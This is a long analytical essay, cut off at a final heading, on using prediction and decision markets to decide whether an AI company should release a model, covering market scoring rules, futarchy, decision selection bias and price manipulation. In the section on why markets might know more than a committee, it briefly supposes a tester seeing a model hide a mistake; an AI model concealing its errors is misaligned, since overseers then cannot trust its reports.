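| Second trader buys 28,918 "no incident" | 2 cents | Gains $2,931 | Loses $25,987 |
| Sponsor | | Loses $6,730 | Gains $32,188 |

The sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, about $6,931 here. *Day 9*, a set of lecture slides by Osterrieder, gives a short proof. The sponsor collects the final value of C minus its starting value of b ln 2, and pays $1 for each winning contract. The final value of C is at least the number of winning contracts, because that number appears in one of the two terms inside the formula. The payout therefore exceeds the money collected by at most b ln 2.

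The rule is a version of the logarithmic score, which, like the related Brier score, rewards honest forecasts. Each trader receives the score for their own forecast minus the score for the forecast they replaced. When these payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last forecast's score minus the first's. The sponsor therefore pays a thousand traders no more in total than it would pay one trader who made the same final forecast.

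Starting at 50% wastes money on a question like this, since the first trader earned $3,799 just for knowing that incidents are unlikely. Hanson points out that a sponsor can expect to pay least by starting at its own best estimate. If the sponsor starts at 2% and that estimate is sound, its expected loss is at most $980. But the limit of b ln 2 no longer applies, and the sponsor loses $39,120 if traders become certain that an incident will happen and it does.

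The reward for good research also shrinks. A trader who discovers that the true chance is 0.5%, and moves the price there from 2%, gains $152 if there is no incident and loses $13,863 if there is one. The expected profit is about $82, which won't pay for much investigation. To raise it to $8,200, the sponsor would have to set b to $1 million and accept a worst-case loss of $3.9 million. The Brier score also gives little reward for improving forecasts of rare events.

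### One market for each option

A board can't use a single market on serious incidents to decide whether to release a model, because traders have to guess what the company will do. A decision market has a separate market for each option. In the release example, one would cover incidents if the company releases the model now, and another would cover incidents if it waits three months.

When the company decides, the market for the option it rejected closes and everyone gets their money back. Suppose a trader buys 100,000 "incident if released" contracts at 2 cents each. If the company waits, the trader gets the $2,000 back. If it releases the model, the trader receives $100,000 after an incident and nothing otherwise. Because of the refund, traders only have to consider what would happen if the company released the model, not whether it will, so the price is a conditional forecast.

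Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) shows how awkward it is to infer a decision's effect from ordinary markets. After a scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of a Democratic primary in Maine rose from 9% to 96%, and the party's chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise by the 87-point rise suggests that Platner's candidacy was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. But this assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only by making Platner more likely to leave. Conditional contracts would have given the figure directly, even before the scandal.

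Hanson's *Conditional Markets* builds the same market without refunds by splitting $1 into contracts for every combination of decision and outcome, using the example of moving troops and going to war. For a model release, one contract would pay $1 if the company releases the model and an incident follows. If that contract trades at 1.2 cents, and a contract that pays $1 for any release trades at 60 cents, the implied chance of an incident given release is 1.2 divided by 60, or 2%.

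The logarithmic rule suits this arrangement because a bet on incidents given release leaves the probability of release unchanged. Hanson proves that no other market scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. With another rule, someone who knew only about cyberattacks might accidentally change the market's forecast of the board's decision.

### Combining the prices with an outcome measure

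Suppose the two markets settle at 2 cents for release and 0.5 cents for waiting. As before, the board can weigh the gap of 1.5 percentage points against the $1 billion benefit of early release. It would wait if it put the cost of an incident at $70 billion and release if it put the cost at $60 billion. It can revise that cost without consulting the traders, so this design separates facts from values well.

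These markets only cover whether an incident happens, though, not how bad it is or whether the model turns out to be as useful as expected. Traders could instead bet on the outcome measure itself, with a contract that pays more when the measure is higher. If the measure can range from −$70 billion to +$1 billion, the contract could pay nothing at the bottom, $1 at the top and a proportional amount in between.

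With the same forecasts and a cost of $70 billion per incident, the contract would trade at 98.03 cents if the company releases and 98.10 cents if it waits. That 0.07-cent gap would be very hard to distinguish from random price movement. The gap is so small because the contract's scale has to cover a disaster that will probably not happen. For AI releases, separate markets on a few kinds of incident would usually give a board clearer information, though the board would have to add up the results itself.

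Some designs use only one market. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) describes one for organizations that run largely on computer code and whose members vote with digital tokens. Members pick a policy and a target, such as a certain amount of trading by a set date. They adopt the policy if traders think it would meet the target, and otherwise close the market.

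An AI company could do the same by releasing a model only if the "incident if released" price was below 1 cent. But without the other price, it wouldn't know how much of the risk came from the release. If the risk was 2% with the release and 1.9% without it because of competitors' models, releasing would add only 0.1 percentage points. At $70 billion per incident, the expected cost of that added risk would be $70 million, far less than the $1 billion benefit.

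The company also has to define "waiting" precisely. In *Futarchy Details*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that the two prices may be almost equal if traders expect the organization to adopt a rejected proposal soon anyway. His solution is to have the market decide first whether to rule the proposal out for a long time if it fails. An AI company could simply promise that "waiting" means at least three months.

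Even with clear terms, the difference between the prices equals the causal effect of releasing only if there is no decision selection bias. This bias can arise when the company knows something the traders don't.

### Futarchy's rules

Futarchy would use decision markets to run a country. Elected representatives would define national welfare but would no longer choose policies. Anyone could propose a policy by paying a fee, and market prices would determine whether it became law.

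Hanson sketches starting rules under which a proposer pays a $100,000 fee and gets back ten times that amount if the policy passes. Without a fee, people would have to keep checking a flood of proposals for threats to their interests. In the later blog post, he prefers to auction a fixed number of slots, perhaps one a week, and to pay successful proposers about a third of what traders think the policy is worth.

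Each proposal states a short period in which it can pass. During that period, traders bet on what national welfare will be if the policy passes and if it doesn't. The policy becomes law immediately if the price for welfare with the policy is clearly higher than the price for welfare without it, and no market triggers the veto based on next year's definition of welfare.

In these rules, "clearly" means that the gap between the two markets is, on average, at least twice the spread in each of them, in each of two consecutive weeks. A market's spread is the difference between the highest price anyone offers to pay and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell. If the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5 cents, the gap has to be at least 1 cent. In the blog post, Hanson instead proposes a statistical test to estimate how likely the gap is to be noise.

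Courts can strike down a policy that violates constitutional rights or substantially changes how the government measures welfare. But traders can approve looser rules for the markets themselves. For example, they could reduce the time a price gap must last from a year to a week.

When the period ends, traders get refunds on every bet about the option the country didn't take. The other bets settle once government agencies publish the welfare figure. If the figure is 0.127, each contract pays 0.127 units of whatever asset the market uses, such as index fund shares. Legislators may change the definition of welfare in the meantime, so the agencies have to keep calculating each old version until every bet on it has settled.

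A company could copy most of this. Its board would define the measure, product teams would propose releases, and an outside auditor would count incidents a year later. The elected legislature is the hardest part to copy, because a board's authority comes from the company's owners.

### Advice, vetoes and binding decisions

A company can treat market prices as advice, let them block a release, or bind itself to follow them. The same prices can lead to different decisions depending on which it chooses.

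Suppose contracts on the outcome measure trade at 98.03 cents for release and 98.10 cents for waiting, and the company's rule ignores any gap smaller than 0.1 cents.

| Role of the market | What happens |
|---|---|
| Advice | The board sees that traders slightly favour waiting, then decides for itself |
| Veto | The board may release, because traders have not clearly predicted harm |
| Binding approval | The company waits, because traders have not clearly predicted a benefit |

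Choosing between a veto and binding approval therefore means deciding which side to favor when the forecast is unclear. This is a value judgment, and a company could easily make it by accident while drafting what looked like a technical rule.

Hanson gives a corporate example of a binding market. In it, a company's charter requires the board to dismiss the chief executive if traders clearly value the company's stock more under a new one. The difference is clear if, for 90% of the last week of the quarter, the highest offer to buy the stock should the chief executive leave is above the lowest offer to sell it should the chief executive stay. Hanson thinks boards tend to wait too long to fire a bad chief executive, partly because chief executives often choose the board. AI companies have a comparable conflict of interest over releases.

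Binding rules would make it harder for a company to ignore bad news, but they would also stop the board from acting on evidence it couldn't share with traders. I think a limited veto would suit AI releases better. If the "incident if released" price went above an agreed level, the company would have to delay the release and explain publicly why it still wanted to go ahead. The board would remain responsible for the decision, and a mistaken price would delay the release by a few weeks rather than cause an incident.

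### Why a market might know more than a committee

The information that matters for a release is scattered among many people. A tester may have seen the model hide a mistake, an engineer may know that the monitoring system often fails, and a security researcher outside the company may know what criminals are trying to do. The organizers of a panel would have to find and invite these people. In a market, they can take part without being found, and they have a reason to, because they can profit by trading on what they know.

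Hanson argues that betting also discourages people who don't know much. Some realize they know too little and stay out, and the rest eventually lose their money. An employee who thinks the chief executive is wrong can bet anonymously without risking their job. Hanson would make the chief executive and other insiders trade under their own names, so everyone could take their interests into account.

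Markets can be accurate even when most traders are biased. Hanson describes a study of election betting in which traders tended to expect their favourite candidate to win. But the traders who posted offers made one-sixth as many errors as those who accepted them, and invested twice as much, which gave them more influence on the price.

Hanson's evidence includes betting markets that beat national polls in 451 of almost 600 comparisons, and markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight. Orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts. But all these questions came up repeatedly and were settled quickly, unlike questions about rare AI incidents. Hanson conceded in 2007 that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, the closest thing he discusses to an expert panel.

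Some suggestive evidence has emerged since then. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) reports that in June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme, while prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week. American bombers were already on their way. This is one case, and 58% is not a confident forecast, but it would have been more useful to a shipping company than the experts' view.

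### Markets and panels for a release decision

Neither method has a clear cost advantage. A small market with a b of $10,000 costs much less than several months of specialists' time, and because of the refunds the sponsor pays for only one of the two markets. But a market that small offers traders so little for studying a rare event that nobody may research the forecast. With a panel, the sponsor pays members for their research whether or not it changes the forecast.

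Secrecy is a bigger problem for markets than for panels. A company can show a panel its unpublished test results under a confidentiality agreement. Public traders would have to bet on a model they had never used, and a sudden jump in the price could reveal that testers had found something dangerous. Hanson suggests that governments could handle military decisions with private markets, in which only certain people could trade or see prices. An AI company could limit its market to staff and outside assessors, but excluding the public would remove much of the reason for using a market.

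A price also comes without an explanation. If a panel reports a 2% risk and says that most of it comes from one weak filter, the company can fix the filter, but it couldn't learn about the filter from a price of 2 cents. Once traders have bet, they have some reason to explain their views, because they profit if others come to agree with them. But they can exaggerate, and they have no duty to answer a board's questions. Asterisk suggests that people who want forecasts also want background and the chance to ask follow-up questions, which chatbots can provide and prediction markets can't.

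Markets are faster than Delphi studies, which take months. The price in the Platner market moved 87 points in a day. The two-week test in Hanson's rules would slow a binding market, but it would still fit between two releases. A market could also stay open after the release, so the board could see the risk changing and withdraw the model if necessary.

A company could use both a panel and a market by asking the panel for a forecast and its reasons, then starting the automated market maker at the panel's figure. This would follow Hanson's advice to start at the sponsor's best estimate, and traders would earn money only by improving on the panel's forecast. If the panel said 2% and the price then rose to 4 cents, the board could ask the experts what they might have missed.

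## Whether a conditional forecast shows what a decision would cause

Decision markets produce conditional forecasts, but a board needs to know the causal effect of releasing its model. The two can differ greatly when the company bases its decision on evidence that traders lack.

### Accurate prices in the wrong order

Suppose a company runs a final safety test and releases the model only if the result is clean. Traders know this rule, but they have to bet before the result comes out. They also know the following figures:

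| Test result | Chance of this result | Incident risk if released | Incident risk if held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Bad | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Bets on release count only if the company releases the model, and it releases only after a clean test, so the "incident if released" contract trades at 1 cent. The company holds the model only after a bad test, so the "incident if held" contract trades at 4 cents. Both prices are correct conditional forecasts, and a trader who bet against either would lose money on average.

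Holding is safer whatever the test shows. Always releasing would carry a risk of 4.8% (80% of 1% plus 20% of 20%), while always holding would carry a risk of 1.2%. But a board that compared the two conditional forecasts would think releasing was three percentage points safer than holding.

If early release is worth $1 billion and an incident costs $60 billion, the company's rule does better than always releasing or always holding. The overall risk of an incident under the rule is 1.6%. But if the board took the prices to mean that release was safe and dropped the test, the risk would triple to 4.8%.

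The board can also go wrong if it keeps the test. After a clean result, releasing the model raises the risk of an incident from 0.5% to 1%. If an incident would cost $250 billion, the added risk has an expected cost of $1.25 billion. That is more than the benefit of release, so the company should hold the model even after a clean result, but a board that relied on the prices would release it.

This error is called decision selection bias. Statisticians write P(incident | release) for the chance of an incident when we see a release, and P(incident | do(release)) for the chance if somebody forces the release regardless of the test. Here they are 1% and 4.8%.

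Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which traders bet on a company's share price with and without its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth in each case, while traders know only a range. On average, the shares would be worth more if the board dismissed the chief executive, but their conditional price is higher if the chief executive stays. Hanson chose this example to make the bias as bad as possible and finds that the bias rarely reverses the choice under other assumptions. However, a release that depends on a private safety test is close to this worst case, because the test result affects both the decision and the risk.

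The bias can arise even when no one has private information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes a hypothetical American election in which everyone agrees that the winner has no effect on the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack, which is two in seven either way. However, both the election result and the risk depend on whether Kim Jong Un stays in power. The conditional forecasts are therefore one in three if Hillary Clinton wins and one in four if Jeb Bush wins, so voters who followed them would elect Bush to reduce a risk that his winning would not change. Similarly, a wave of cyberattacks could make companies hold back their models and also cause incidents, which would make holding back look dangerous.

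One remedy is to run separate markets for each possible state of the world and average the results. In the release example, this would take four markets, one for each combination of test result and decision. But the company never releases after a bad test or holds after a clean one, so two of the four would always end in refunds. The number of markets also doubles with each added yes-or-no factor. Ten factors would require 1,024 markets for each option, and people might still disagree about whether those were the right ten.

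### Would a pause on AI training cause a disaster?

A case from 2026 shows how misleading a reasonable conditional forecast can be. FutureSearch, a company that offers AI forecasts, reports in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* that it asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage. The model put it at about 62% if the United States legislated a pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. Read as causal, these figures would mean that a pause made such an event almost eight times as likely.

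The model's written reasoning shows that its forecast had a different meaning. The model estimated only a 1.5% chance of a pause because the president and Congress opposed that kind of intervention. Only a severe shock was likely to change their minds within a few weeks, and such a shock would probably involve serious damage.

These forecasts could be correct even if a pause would help. Suppose a shock would lead to a 70% chance of disaster without a pause and 62% with one. Congress would pass a pause only after such a shock, so the forecast given a pause would still be 62%, even though the pause would reduce the risk by eight points.

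FutureSearch thinks conditional forecasts can be causal if four conditions hold. A release decision meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | Problem if it fails | Does a release decision meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| One specific person decides | Forecasters start to consider what would make a committee agree | Partly: at OpenAI, an advisory group recommends and leadership decides |
| The decision maker supplies the context | Forecasters can add little | Only if the company shares confidential test results |
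| The decision is soon | Forecasters have to guess how the world will change first | Usually |
| The decision is hard to undo | Forecasters have to guess whether it will last | Often not: a company can release a held model a week later |

FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster has to include other people's reactions, which matters for a release because a competitor might respond by launching its own model early. FutureSearch points out that there is more than one causal question. For example, a public donation may attract other donors, while an anonymous one won't. Likewise, a board has to say whether it is asking about the effect of its model alone or the effect after competitors respond.

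FutureSearch bases its claim that the method works on the reasoning it has seen from the forecaster. The underlying forecaster has a track record, but that record can't show whether the forecasts for rejected options were right, because nobody finds out what those options would have led to. FutureSearch also acknowledges that it has not fixed the training pause example. Congress has many members, and it can pass a measure a month after rejecting it.

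Organizers of an expert panel can similarly ask members what would happen if the board ordered a release before seeing the test result, and can pay them for their time whatever the board does. A decision market is less flexible because traders earn money only on the option the company chooses.

### Two coins

The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), argues that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision. For example, a bent coin might be equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is then worth 40 cents. But if the seller will scan the coin after the sale and give a refund unless heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the buyer loses nothing if the coin has only a 20% chance of landing heads.

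Dynomight then replaces the scanner with a market. If a low final price leads to a refund, and other traders may know something about the coin, a trader should bid more than 40 cents. The increase will probably be smaller than with a scanner, because a market is less reliable.

The bias can also put two options in the wrong order. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. At the end of the week, the organizer will flip the coin whose contracts cost more and give refunds on the other. Coin A is the better choice for now, but traders should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise and its contracts will pay $1. If somebody discovers that it always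 lands tails, its price will fall and buyers will get their money back.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can solve this as long as low prices lead to refunds. Two people might agree about every case in which a bet counts but disagree about the cases in which it is refunded. Any formula gives them the same expected payment, so they will bid the same amount even though they disagree about the overall probability.

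In the release example, both might put the risk of releasing after a clean test at 1%, while one puts the risk of releasing after a bad test at 20% and the other at 90%. Their estimates of the risk of always releasing would then be 4.8% and 18.8%. Neither can profit from being right, since the company never releases after a bad test.

The proof is a good reason not to use prices to decide whether to drop the test. It matters less to a board that will always keep the test, because that board doesn't need to know which of the two is right about bad models.

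### The Manifold experiment

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned the two coins into a real market and announced that the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before the market closed. As Dynomight had predicted, traders paid much more for coin B. Its price rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter. Another user set up more markets for betting on the first ones, but the price gap remained.

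This is good evidence that traders respond to refunds as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that futarchy makes bad decisions. The early prices were poor forecasts, but they didn't have to lead to a bad choice. By the close, everyone would know whether coin B always landed heads, so the market would choose it if it did and coin A otherwise. That gives an 84% chance of heads, compared with 60% for choosing coin A at the start.

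Dynomight then described a version in which they could. Each day, there is a one-in-30 chance that the market closes immediately and a one-in-30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out, so the market is equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out. If traders expect coin B to stay more expensive, a fair price for it is about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organizer will flip coin B even though coin A has a slightly better chance.

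A one-point mistake hardly matters, but the same calculation gives a price of 62 cents for a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads. The market would still choose that coin over coin A, which would lower the chance of heads by 15 percentage points.

### Hanson's answers

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He says the bias arises because the decision-maker uses information that comes out after traders have set the prices. He has warned about this problem since 1999 and thinks practical markets can avoid it.

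His main advice is to make sure the decision doesn't use information missing from the prices. The organization can let the market decide, publish what the decision makers know, or allow them and other insiders to trade. It should also announce exactly when it will decide, measure prices over a short period, and pay more for information just before the decision so that people don't save it for later.

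An AI company could apply this by publishing its final test result before trading starts. The "incident if released" price would then be 1% after a clean result and 20% after a bad one. But if traders know that the company always releases after a clean test, they won't expect a bet on holding to count after one, and the "incident if held" price could be almost anything. Publishing the result therefore works only if the company hasn't already decided how to act on it.

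If the company doesn't know when it will decide, Hanson suggests running a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. A company that might release in any week of a three-month period would run up to 13 sets of markets. In each set, traders could bet on releasing now, holding the model for the full period, or waiting another week. This deals with the random closing time in the coin example, but it spreads the same few traders over many more markets.

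Hanson's proposed rules for futarchy require a clear price gap in each of two consecutive weeks, which is in tension with keeping the measuring period short. A new test result during those two weeks could change which option wins, and early traders would take that into account. A shorter period would reduce the bias but also make the price cheaper to manipulate.

### When the market decides

Hanson argues for letting the market decide because the decision then depends only on prices that everyone can see. Anders_H also thought that a binding promise to follow the market would work in theory, as long as traders in the losing market got refunds. But people have to trade before they know the final prices.

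In the comments on Dynomight's post, one reader objects that the coin argument fails for the trader whose bid makes an option win. In the reader's example, a trader believes a coin has a 40% chance of heads and accidentally pushes its price from 40 to 51 cents, just above the level at which the organizer will flip it. With five minutes left, the trader should sell rather than assume that somebody else must know the coin is good. On this view, refunds inflate the prices of options that probably won't win, but the market can still choose the best one.

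This is a good reply if the market closes at a known time and no new information comes out shortly before. It doesn't help when the closing time is random, because traders may be willing to hold coin B even while it is ahead. Even with a known closing time, the price of the losing option may be wrong, so the board may not learn how far apart the two risks are, which it has to know to weigh the risk of release against a benefit of $1 billion.

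Traders' expectations about each other can also bias conditional forecasts. Suppose criminals are equally likely to be quiet or active over the next year. Releasing the model raises the risk of an incident from 0.5% to 1% if they are quiet and from 4% to 5% if they are active. Traders each know a little about the criminals, and they all expect the market to approve the release nine times in ten in a quiet year but only one time in ten in an active year. Approval would then suggest a quiet year. The conditional forecasts would be 1.4% for releasing the model and 3.65% for holding it back, whereas the causal figures are 3% and 2.25%.

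A trader who was sure the year would be quiet could break this pattern. Knowing that an "incident if held" contract was worth only half a cent, they could sell it until holding became the cheaper option and expect to profit. But an unsure trader would take a real risk by doing this. The pattern is therefore most likely to last when nobody knows much, which is when a board would most want a market's help.

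*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* argues that the coin example is artificial because it needs exact odds, a planned announcement before the market closes, and a decision that depends on that market alone. The newsletter compares the example to gerrymandering, which is a serious problem for elections but not a reason to abandon them. For AI releases, though, planned announcements are common, and companies often know when a final test or outside assessor's report is due. A company can avoid this problem by opening the market after the report, if it is willing to share the findings with traders.

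The newsletter also describes a test of futarchy in which a user called Tumbles played a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against a decision market. Tumbles locked in each move before betting opened. Traders bet on which move would give their side the best chance of winning the match, and the option with the highest price became their move. The traders won 4–3, but choosing moves at random would win half of all such matches, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the market works.

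### Traders who gain from a worse choice

Even if traders know everything the company knows, they may have a reason to lie. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no ordinary scoring rule can always reward honest forecasts in a market whose sponsor simply picks the option that looks best. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, explains why, using the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time.

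The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing the project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70% and that B's is correct. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, the market for A refunds its bets, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and the project's chance of finishing on time falls by 10 points. The market for B then refunds the false bets, and the expert gets paid for improving the forecast for A. With the automated market maker from the earlier example and a b of $10,000, the expected profit is about $216.

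The expert can have an incentive to lie even without caring who gets the job, because a trader can earn money only by improving the forecast for the option that wins. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that trades in a market that ends in refunds have no financial effect on the trader, so this kind of lie can cost the expert nothing.

Something similar could happen with a safety test. Suppose "incident if released" costs 1 cent, "incident if held" costs 4 cents, and the company chooses the option with the lower price. A tester learns that the result is bad and the true risk of release is 20%. If the tester pushes the first price up to 20 cents, the company will hold the model and refund the tester's bets. If the tester stops at 3.9 cents, the company will release the model, and the tester can expect to make about $2,500 in a market with a b of $10,000. Letting insiders trade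 therefore does not ensure that they reveal what they know.

Other traders could spoil this plan. Anyone who had bet against an incident and then worked out what the tester knew would want to push the price above 4 cents to get a refund. The proof covers one trade at a time, as if nobody would trade afterwards, so it doesn't show that decision markets usually fail, but it does mean a company can't assume traders will be honest just because they have money at stake. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem.

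### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues found a way to reward traders for honest forecasts. The sponsor chooses partly at random, so every option has some chance of being chosen, and divides each trader's score by the probability of the chosen option. If that option had a 10% chance, for example, the sponsor multiplies the scores for it by 10. The larger payment offsets the smaller chance of being paid, so a trader's expected reward is the same as if every option had its own ordinary prediction market. Traders therefore make no extra profit by trying to change the decision.

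They also proved that this works only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two people who disagree only about that option will always earn the same amount, so the market can't reward the one who is right. This extends Othman and Sandholm's result from sponsors who always pick the best-looking option to all sponsors who rule out at least one option.

The probability can be very small, but the smaller it is, the more the sponsor can lose. Suppose a company usually holds a model after a bad test but releases it anyway with a small probability. Releasing the model costs $8.6 billion more on average than holding it, because release raises the risk of an incident by 16 percentage points, an incident costs $60 billion, and early release is worth $1 billion. The "incident if released" market has a b of $10,000 and starts at 50%, which would normally limit the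 sponsor's loss to $6,931.

| Chance of release after a bad test | Average cost of the random releases | Sponsor's largest possible loss in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $860 million | $69,315 |
| 1% | $86 million | $693,147 |
| 0.1% | $8.6 million | $6.9 million |

The sponsor can also start with a budget and calculate the lowest chance of release that the budget allows. With $100,000 to pay traders, the company would have to set that chance at 6.9% or higher. A large AI company could afford much more, so its losses in the market are probably not the main obstacle.

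Traders face larger losses too. In the earlier automated market maker example, one trader stood to lose $25,987 if an incident happened. With a 1% chance of release, that loss would become $2.6 million. The company would have to make sure traders could pay, perhaps by asking for large deposits. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run this kind of market by having traders buy and sell contracts instead of reporting whole forecasts. Their expected payments are the same either way, though the actual payments may vary more or less.

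### Releasing a dangerous model at random

The harder problem is that the company must be willing to act on the random draw. Chen and colleagues say that hiring a slower developer at random is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager. Releasing a model that has just failed its safety test would be even less credible. If traders expect the board to block any dangerous release that the draw selects, such a release has no real chance of happening, and they have no reason to forecast its outcome honestly.

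Keeping the promise would be hard to defend. Unlike patients in a medical trial, the people harmed by a random release would not have agreed to take part. The company would also already have strong evidence that releasing was the worse option, whereas doctors in a trial usually don't know which treatment is better. If the company's published safety framework ruled out release after a failed test, each random release would also break its own rules, and California can fine large developers for that.

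*Decision Selection Bias* describes two ways to limit the randomness. In one, the organization rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to decide. Traders bet only on what happens in those cases. This would give the correct figures of 4.8% for always releasing and 1.2% for always holding, but the company would release one in every 72 models that failed the test, at an average cost of about $119 million per failed model.

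Hanson's other suggestion is much safer. He would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that an organization would otherwise accept, because occasionally missing a good change usually does less harm than occasionally making a bad one. An AI company would hold back one in 20 of the models that passed its test, and would never release a model that failed.

A commenter on Hanson's post asks whether the market would have to cover only the random rejections. The release example suggests that it would, because if the "incident if held" market counted every held model, most of them would still have failed the test.

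| Design | Price if released | Price if held |
|---|---|---|
| The company always follows the test | 1% | 4% |
| It holds 5% of clean models at random, and bets on holding count for every held model | 1% | 3.4% |
| It holds 5% of clean models at random, and bets on holding count only for those models | 1% | 0.5% |
| It uses the two dice and the coin, and bets count only when the coin decides | 4.8% | 1.2% |

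The third design gives a board with a clean model the comparison it needs. It doesn't show what would happen if the company dropped the test, but the company shouldn't drop the test just to find out.

Holding a clean model for three months costs users $1 billion and avoids $0.3 billion in expected losses from incidents. Doing this 5% of the time costs a net average of $35 million per clean model. That is a lot to pay for a better forecast, although it doesn't expose anyone to a dangerous model. The company would also have to make holding the default, because if release were the default, randomly rejecting a staff proposal to hold a model would release it.

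Bets on holding would count only 4% of the time, because 80% of models pass and the company holds 5% of those. A trader who would normally expect to make $82 from good research would therefore expect to make only about $3. Multiplying the payments by 25 would restore the $82 but also multiply the possible losses by 25.

For AI releases, the best approach is probably to apply a risk threshold before the market opens. If testing shows that a model exceeds the threshold, the company holds it back and runs no market. Otherwise, the company shares the test result with traders and lets them compare options it could accept, such as a public release, a release to a small group of partners, and a three-month delay. The company could then give each option a real chance of being chosen without having to release a model it believed was too dangerous.

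## Manipulation of prices, outcomes and decisions

Even a well-designed decision market can mislead a board if someone gains from interfering with it. People can manipulate the price, influence the event that determines the contracts' payout, trade on inside knowledge, or trade on a decision they help to make. These acts affect accuracy in different ways, so a rule that stops one may make the forecast worse.

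| Act | Example in a release market | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a price | A manager who wants a launch bets heavily against an incident | Less accurate at first, but possibly more accurate later if the chance of profit attracts informed traders |
| Altering the event or its measurement | Staff make incidents harder to report | The price can match the official count and still say little about harm |
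| Trading on inside knowledge | A tester who has found a flaw bets on an incident | More accurate, unless outsiders stop trading |
| Trading by decision makers | A director bets and then votes on the release | More accurate if the bet reveals what the director knows, but the director now has a stake in the vote |

### What it costs to push a price

Suppose a company has agreed to delay any model whose "incident if released" contract trades above 3 cents. Traders put the risk at 10%, and a manager who wants the launch decides to push the price down to 3 cents. If the market uses the automated market maker described earlier, with b set to $10,000, the manager has to buy 12,789 "no incident" contracts, which cost about $12,040.

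Most of that money will probably come back. If the company releases the model and no incident follows, the manager makes $749. If there is an incident, the manager loses the whole $12,040. When 10% is the correct risk and nobody trades the price back up, the average loss is small:

Expected loss = 10% × $12,040 − 90% × $749 = about $530

In the release example, having the model three months early is worth $1 billion to users. If the company collects even a tenth of that, it gains $100 million from a manipulation that costs $530. Everyone else does badly, because releasing the model at a 10% risk of a $60 billion incident, instead of holding it back at a 0.5% risk, adds $5.7 billion of expected loss.

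Making the market bigger doesn't solve this. The manager's expected loss grows in proportion to b, so b would have to be about $1.9 billion for the loss to reach $100 million. A sponsor who started such a market at 50% could lose $1.3 billion. Other traders have to provide the protection. Anyone who moves the price back to 10 cents can expect to earn the $530 that the manager loses, and the manager then has to find another $12,040 to push it down again.

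Refunds help manipulators in both directions. A manager who fails to get the price low enough gets a refund and loses nothing. A competitor who wants to block a safe model does even better, because the refund comes when the manipulation succeeds. If the true risk is 0.5%, raising the price to 3 cents costs only about $254, and the competitor gets that back if the model is held. This makes even a limited veto based on a market price cheap to abuse.

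### Why manipulators might improve accuracy

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulation can backfire. Their model includes traders who can work to become better informed and a manipulator who wants the price near a particular target. The manipulator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from the target.

The other traders know roughly what the manipulator wants but not the exact target. They correct for the average target, so it has no effect on prices. They can't correct for the difference between the actual target and the average, which acts like random error that well-informed traders can profit from. The less certain traders are about the target, the more profitable research becomes. If they do enough extra research, the price ends up more accurate than it would have been without a manipulator.

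With the earlier figures, someone who knows that the risk is 10% can expect to earn nothing when the price is 10 cents, but $530 when a manager has pushed it down to 3 cents.

The result depends on its assumptions, though. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders don't mind risk. A trader who corrects the manager's price loses $749 nine times out of ten and makes $12,040 the other time. Many people would turn down that bet, especially if their money would be tied up for a year.

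Traders must also be able to find out the truth with effort. This is the weakest assumption for AI releases, because the company controls access to the model and the test results. An outsider may suspect that 3 cents is too low but have no way to learn whether the right figure is 4 cents or 10.

Hanson says in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that two laboratory studies confirmed the theory's predictions. He expects real-money markets to become more accurate as the number of rich people known to want to manipulate them grows, provided almost anyone can trade. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents laboratory evidence against the view that these markets are robust to manipulation. Laboratory traders are usually students betting on abstract questions, so experiments on real markets are more informative.

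### An experiment on 817 markets

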